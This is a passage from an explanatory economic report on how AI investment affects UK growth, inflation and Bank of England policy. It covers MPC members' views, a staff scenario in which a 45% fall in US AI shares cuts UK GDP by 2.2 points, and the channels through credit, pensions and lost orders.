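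The Bank would have less reason to respond if the shortage were brief, because a single jump in prices drops out of the annual inflation rate after a year. High chip prices encourage manufacturers to build more capacity, and the Bank forecasts that import prices will be almost flat in 2028. Tariffs elsewhere could also lead Chinese exporters to sell more goods to Britain at lower prices. But if AI companies' orders keep growing faster than chip factories can expand, chip prices could continue to rise.

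### What the Bank assumes about potential output

Growth in potential output is roughly growth in the supply of labour plus trend growth in productivity. The MPC assumes a productivity trend of 1% a year, and the Bank expects the recent 1.5% growth in output per worker to fall back towards that rate.

The Bank of England cited Box C of the February report, a section on the outlook, when it warned that weak productivity growth could push up companies' costs. By November it was instead stressing that AI adoption might speed up and raise potential growth within the forecast period, though the size and timing of any boost were very uncertain.

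Even so, the Bank forecasts only modest productivity growth. It expects output per worker to grow by 0.7% in 2027 and 0.8% in both 2028 and 2029. In July, it forecast 1.0% for 2028. These figures use employment data from the Labour Force Survey, so they are not directly comparable with the 1.5% above, but they are too low to include much of the gains that firms predict.

The Bank's figures for growth and slack provide another check. If GDP grows by 1.0% in 2027 while slack widens from 1.0% to 1.2%, potential output must grow by about 1.2%. The same calculation gives 1.5% for 2028. The two-year total is 2.7%, compared with 2.5% in the July forecast, but rounding alone could explain the difference.

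The Bank's forecast for GDP growth in 2026 is a percentage point higher than in July, but its estimate of slack at the end of the year is only 0.3 points lower. Unless the Bank has also revised its estimate of slack at the start of the year, it must now think that the economy's potential output grew by about 0.7% more this year than it had assumed. If it had treated all the extra growth as demand, its estimate of slack would have fallen to 0.3%, and the argument for higher interest rates would be much stronger. The Bank does not attribute the extra capacity to AI, and in its projections for later years it treats the improvement as a one-off.

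If the forecast included firms' expectations, productivity growth would be 0.7 percentage points a year higher, and potential output would be about 2% higher after three years. If demand did not respond at all, slack at the end of 2029 would be more than 3% instead of 1.1%, enough to push inflation well below target unless the MPC cut rates. The Bank expects firms' wage costs per unit of output to be rising by 2.4% a year at the end of 2027. With the extra productivity growth and the same pay rises, they would be rising by 1.7%.

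Higher official productivity figures do not by themselves justify a higher estimate of potential output. When the ONS revised its past figures this autumn, it found more output per hour but correspondingly fewer hours, and the Bank concluded that the economy's past capacity was unchanged. Similarly, if the Bank raised trend productivity growth to 1.3% and cut its assumption for hours by 0.3 points, its forecast for potential output would not change. AI would raise potential output only by letting people produce more in the hours they actually work.

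### If the recent resilience fades

The Bank published two scenarios alongside its central projection. In one, energy prices rise sharply again and inflation is still 5.5% at the end of 2027. In the other, energy prices are the same as in the central projection, but domestic spending is much weaker.

| Fourth quarter | 2027, central | 2027, weaker demand | 2028, central | 2028, weaker demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
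| GDP growth on a year earlier | 1.0% | 0.3% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Unemployment | 5.0% | 5.3% | 5.1% | 5.5% |
| Inflation | 4.0% | 3.6% | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| Slack | 1.2% | 1.8% | 1.3% | 1.7% |

In this scenario, some households run out of the savings that have supported their spending this year. Companies have absorbed part of their higher costs by accepting lower profits, and some can no longer afford to. They invest less, cut jobs or go bankrupt. Weak demand then prevents any second-round effects, so inflation falls well below the target once energy prices stop rising.

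AI does not cause this downturn, and the Bank's view that the AI boost may be relatively durable suggests that AI could soften it. The difference between the two projections for 2027 is 0.7% of GDP, or about £20 billion a year, roughly twice what AI has added so far in 2026. AI suppliers would have to grow much faster to make up that difference, while their customers were short of cash. Companies that have seen little return from an AI project might well also postpone the next one.

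In the weaker-demand scenario, both of the Bank's policy rules still have interest rates rising over the next few quarters because inflation is high at first, so November's rise would not necessarily look like a mistake. Rates are lower than in the central projection mainly from 2028. Averaged over 2027 to 2029, they are 0.5 percentage points lower under one rule and 0.2 points lower under the other.

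### Where MPC members differ

In 2026, MPC members have argued mostly about energy, wages and slack. Andrew Bailey has said the most about AI. He was one of the eight members who voted for a Bank Rate of 4%, four days before he said in Zurich that AI investment was supporting the economy. The two positions are consistent because he expects the large productivity gains to come later.

Clare Lombardelli has been more doubtful about productivity. In February she said that it might prove weaker than the Bank was predicting, according to the financial news service Newsquawk. In November she signalled further rate rises, Popowicz reports. These views are consistent, because an economy with weak productivity can grow less before prices start to rise. Her February warning was about productivity as a whole, and by November the Bank had better data and more reports from firms that AI was saving them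 time.

Members who disagree about slack will tend to disagree about how worrying extra AI demand is. With plenty of unused capacity, a rush of orders for AI systems puts idle people to work and has little effect on prices. Taylor said in February that revisions kept showing more slack and less inflation, and he voted for a cut. In June he still could not "see a case for tightening now", but by November he was voting for a rise with everyone else. Mann, who wanted to go further, had said in February that new analysis had brought her closer to supporting another cut.

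## What would a fall in AI share prices do to UK growth?

A severe fall in AI share prices could reduce UK growth by far more than AI has added to it in 2026. The Bank of England's July 2026 *Financial Stability Report* examines a scenario in which US shares fall by 45% and UK GDP falls by 2.2 percentage points as a result. AI-related activity added about 0.34 points over the first three quarters of 2026.

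Most of that loss came through share and credit markets, which affect firms that have nothing to do with AI. A milder fall, like those of November 2026, would probably do little damage unless lenders also became more cautious.

### How investors could be wrong about a useful technology

A share price reflects what investors expect a company to earn in future, and Bailey argued in Zurich that those expectations could be wrong in several ways even if AI works.

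Investors may expect too much profit from AI companies. City AM's *Andrew Bailey warns on AI* quotes Bailey's earlier remark that they "could overvalue the whole thing". If investors pay £100 billion for a company because they expect it to earn £10 billion a year, and it earns £6 billion, its shares may lose 40% of their value even though the company is still very profitable.

The profits may also come late. An investor who wants a return of 10% a year will pay £62 today for £100 due in five years, but only £39 for £100 due in ten. A five-year delay therefore cuts the price by 38%, even if the company eventually earns every pound that investors expected.

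Bailey's Netscape example is about rival companies. Suppose five companies compete for a market that will make the winner worth £100 billion and the others worth nothing. If each has an equal chance, each is worth £20 billion. If investors pay £60 billion for each, they will have paid £300 billion for companies worth £100 billion in total, and will lose £200 billion between them whichever company wins.

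Bailey's last worry was public trust. Customers who no longer trust AI may stop buying it, and governments may restrict it, which could reduce profits even if the technology has not got worse. EconoTimes reports that he thought public confidence depended on people being able to intervene reliably, and that testing might show a need for more ways to do so.

Bailey did not say that a bubble exists. He went furthest in a BBC interview on 1 October, when he said there could be "some correction of asset prices at some point", as Dina reports.

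High AI share prices may turn out to be justified. The Bank of England attributes part of their rise to good earnings news, and points out that traditional measures of value do not usually capture strong long-term growth. But according to its *All chips in!* (2025), some of those measures for US shares were already close to their dot-com peak by October 2025. After that peak, the Nasdaq index lost more than three-quarters of its value, even though internet use kept growing every year.

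Reported sales are also a less reliable guide to demand than usual. If a chipmaker invests £1 billion in an AI developer and the developer spends the money on the chipmaker's products, the chipmaker's sales rise by £1 billion before any outside customer has paid for AI. The European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns that such circular financing makes the underlying demand hard to gauge.

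### The sell-offs of November 2026

US shares lost more than £2.4 trillion in value on Thursday 5 November, four days before the Zurich lecture. Alencar described a mass sell-off of AI stocks after President Trump's defeat in the midterm elections. The main New York indices regained more than 2% on the day Bailey spoke.

Sarah Breeden, the Deputy Governor for financial stability, told a London conference on 10 November that the recent fall in AI share prices looked orderly and was not a pressing problem, according to Sina's *英国央行副行长：近期AI股抛售有序 暂不构成紧迫风险* (2026).

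In a bigger fall the following week, companies in the Nasdaq composite index lost more than $4 trillion in market value, although prices had partly recovered by 26 November, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). Some hedge funds made the swings worse by selling to reduce their borrowing, but other markets were hardly affected.

The overall fall was smaller than these sums suggest. Financial News' *What did the Bank of England say about UK financial stability risks?* (2026) listed the S&P 500 index of large US companies at 7,573 on 3 November. By 26 November, the date of Financial News' *Bank of England's FPC plans lower bank capital floors* (2026), the index had fallen about 5% to 7,183. London's FTSE 100, which contains few AI companies, was down only 0.3%.

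### $450 billion of new debt

Companies around the world had issued about $450 billion of AI-related debt in 2026 by early September, more than twice the total for all of 2025. The $450 billion figure comes from the record of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee (FPC), which looks for threats to the financial system.

In a narrower estimate from November, the FPC expects AI-related bonds from the five "hyperscalers" to exceed $305 billion this year, about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. The hyperscalers are Meta, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, the technology giants that buy most of the computing power. Morningstar reports that they owe more than $4 trillion, including commitments such as leases and guarantees that do not appear as debt in their accounts.

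An AI company's debt matters for growth because its lenders also lend to other businesses. A fall in its share price makes its shareholders poorer, but if it cannot repay its loans, its lenders lose money too and may lend less to a bakery chain or a housebuilder.

Most hyperscalers have strong credit ratings and modest debts for their size, so the danger is greater among weaker borrowers. In the first half of 2026, AI companies issued 41% of new US high-yield bonds, which are riskier, not counting bonds that only replaced old debt. At the end of 2025, AI companies made up 1% of the main high-yield index.

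Lenders also face a risk because much of the debt pays for data-centre buildings and runs for more than ten years. If a building cannot house the chips used in 2033, its tenant may leave while the owner still has years of repayments to make.

In July the FPC thought the risk had so far been limited because little AI debt was outstanding, but said this was changing quickly. In November the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) described the financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and said stress in one market was increasingly likely to spread to others.

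### How the Bank gets to 2.2 points

Bank staff assumed that investors lose faith in AI's productivity and profits, starting in the United States. In their scenario, US shares fall by 45% over six quarters and the dollar weakens for a long time. Credit spreads, the extra interest companies pay compared with governments, widen by 3.5 percentage points.

| Route to the UK | Share of the loss | Percentage points of GDP |
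|---|---|---|
| Dearer and scarcer credit | about 50% | 1.1 |
| Lower share prices | about 36% | 0.8 |
| Everything else | about 14% | 0.3 |
| Total | 100% | 2.2 |

The total is about £66 billion a year, three times the gap between the central projection for 2027 and the Bank's weaker-demand scenario. If it all came in 2027, the economy would shrink by about 1.2% instead of growing by 1.0%, though a six-quarter slide in share prices would spread the damage over a longer period.

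The Bank gives no probability for this scenario. It assumes that US and UK government bond markets keep working well, and warns that the consequences could be worse if they did not. Investors currently expect AI to raise growth and so help governments manage their debts. If they stopped believing that, heavily indebted governments could face higher borrowing costs just as their tax revenue fell.

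November's 5% fall was a ninth of the size of the fall in the scenario. If the damage is proportional, a lasting fall of that size would take less than 0.1 percentage points off UK GDP through share prices, and almost nothing through credit if spreads did not change. But a small fall often does less than proportional damage, because it rarely forces anyone to sell.

### Lost orders for British suppliers

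A fall in AI share prices would affect UK growth most directly through cancelled AI projects, because the gain so far has come mainly from developing and installing the technology. Growth could slow even if orders did not fall. The table shows what different outcomes would add to GDP growth over the following year, if AI suppliers' output has been adding about 0.45 percentage points a year.

| AI suppliers' output over the next year | Effect on GDP growth, in points |
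|---|---|
| Keeps growing at the 2026 pace | +0.45 |
| Levels off | 0 |
| Loses half of this year's gain | −0.17 |
| Loses all of this year's gain | −0.34 |

The worst of these outcomes would leave growth about 0.8 percentage points lower than the best. That is serious for an economy already expected to slow, but much smaller than the loss in the staff scenario.

Some orders would probably survive a crash, too. A British insurer, for example, pays its AI consultants out of premiums, which do not depend on Nvidia's share price. Its directors might still postpone the next project after reading about a crash, particularly if the last one brought little benefit. Most British firms report small gains from AI or none.

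Data centres depend more on financial markets. The hyperscalers' spare cash is shrinking as they build, so they increasingly need investors' money. Alphabet alone raised almost $85 billion by selling new shares in the second quarter. If share prices fell, companies would have to sell a larger stake to raise the same sum. The UK has the largest pipeline of planned data centres in Europe, and companies would presumably cancel some of them.

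Cancelling planned AI projects would reduce future growth rather than existing output, since construction figures show no building boom yet. The loss would also be smaller than the investment sums in the headlines, because much of the money would have been spent on imported equipment.

### Dearer borrowing

Half of the loss in the Bank's scenario came through credit, and most of the firms affected would have no connection with AI. A company that refinances £10 million of debt when spreads are 3.5 percentage points wider pays an extra £350,000 a year in interest. It may put off building a new warehouse or leave vacancies unfilled.

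Many of the same funds lend to both data centres in Texas and warehouses in Leeds. When these funds lose money on one loan, they want a higher return on the next or have to sell assets they already hold. According to the Bank, UK credit markets follow global sentiment closely, especially in riskier lending.

Several things would limit the damage. British companies and households have less debt than usual, and UK banks have come through stress tests more severe than this scenario. The FPC also sets a 2% capital buffer for banks, which it can reduce in a downturn so that they keep lending. Small firms that borrow from a high-street bank should therefore fare better than heavily indebted firms that rely on bonds or private credit funds.

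The Bank thinks AI companies' demand for capital may be pushing up real interest rates around the world. If a bust reduced that demand, the rate that safe borrowers pay could fall, even as lenders charged riskier borrowers a larger premium over that rate.

The MPC could cut Bank Rate, and at 4% it has plenty of room. But if the crash came in spring 2027, the committee would have to cut rates when inflation was close to its expected peak, trusting weak demand to bring inflation down.

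### Pensions and household wealth

British savers own more AI shares than you would expect from London's stock market. AI companies make up around half of the S&P 500's value, and the S&P 500 makes up around half the value of the world's shares. Someone with a £40,000 pension pot in a fund that tracks world markets therefore has about £10,000 in the S&P 500's AI companies. A 45% fall in US shares would reduce the pot by £9,000, even if no other market fell.

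It is less clear how much this would reduce spending. A 60-year-old about to retire might cancel a new kitchen, but a 35-year-old, who cannot withdraw the money for two decades, may not notice the loss. People with final-salary pensions, whose income depends on past pay, would lose nothing directly.

The damage to confidence could matter more than the direct financial losses. Households have supported the economy this year by saving less, and alarming news about the markets might lead them to rebuild their savings. If they saved one percentage point more of their income, their spending would fall by about 1%. That is equivalent to 0.6% of GDP before subtracting imports, which is more than AI has added so far.

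### Weaker demand from the United States

Americans own more shares than the British, and AI investment has helped support US growth. A crash would therefore cut spending more in the US than in the UK, and British banks, law firms and consultancies would lose some of their best customers. Asian economies that make AI equipment would also buy less from Britain.

In the staff scenario, a weaker dollar hurts British exporters further by making their services more expensive for American customers. In November, however, the dollar rose against the pound while US shares were falling. The pound fell from $1.34 on 3 November to $1.31 on 26 November, according to prices from Financial News. Many other things affect exchange rates, but if the dollar strengthened in a crash, exporters would have some protection and imported servers would cost more.

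Imports would bring some relief. If AI companies ordered fewer memory chips, the shortage would ease, and so would a little of Britain's inflation.

### What would survive

The work of consultants and programmers who install new AI systems is the part of the UK gain most exposed to a fall in share prices. It has supplied most of AI's contribution to growth, and clients can stop commissioning it within months. Some of these people could go back to ordinary software work if their other clients were not also cutting budgets.

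AI systems already running would keep running, so the small productivity gain that firms report should mostly last. Further gains could even cost less, because owners of half-empty data centres would have a strong reason to cut prices, and British firms buy far more computing power than they sell.

Equally large falls in share prices would do different amounts of harm to the UK, depending on which of Bailey's kinds of disappointment caused them. If investors have paid too much, British users lose little apart from the effects of tighter credit. If some AI developers fail, their customers can move to a rival, with some disruption. Late returns would do more harm, because British firms are counting on much larger productivity gains over the next three years and might well face the same delay.

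A fall in AI share prices of a given size would do the most harm to UK growth if it were caused by a loss of trust in the technology. Firms would cancel new projects and might also switch off systems that already save them time, so the UK would lose productivity as well as installation work. Cheap computing power would not help a hospital or bank that had decided AI was unsafe.
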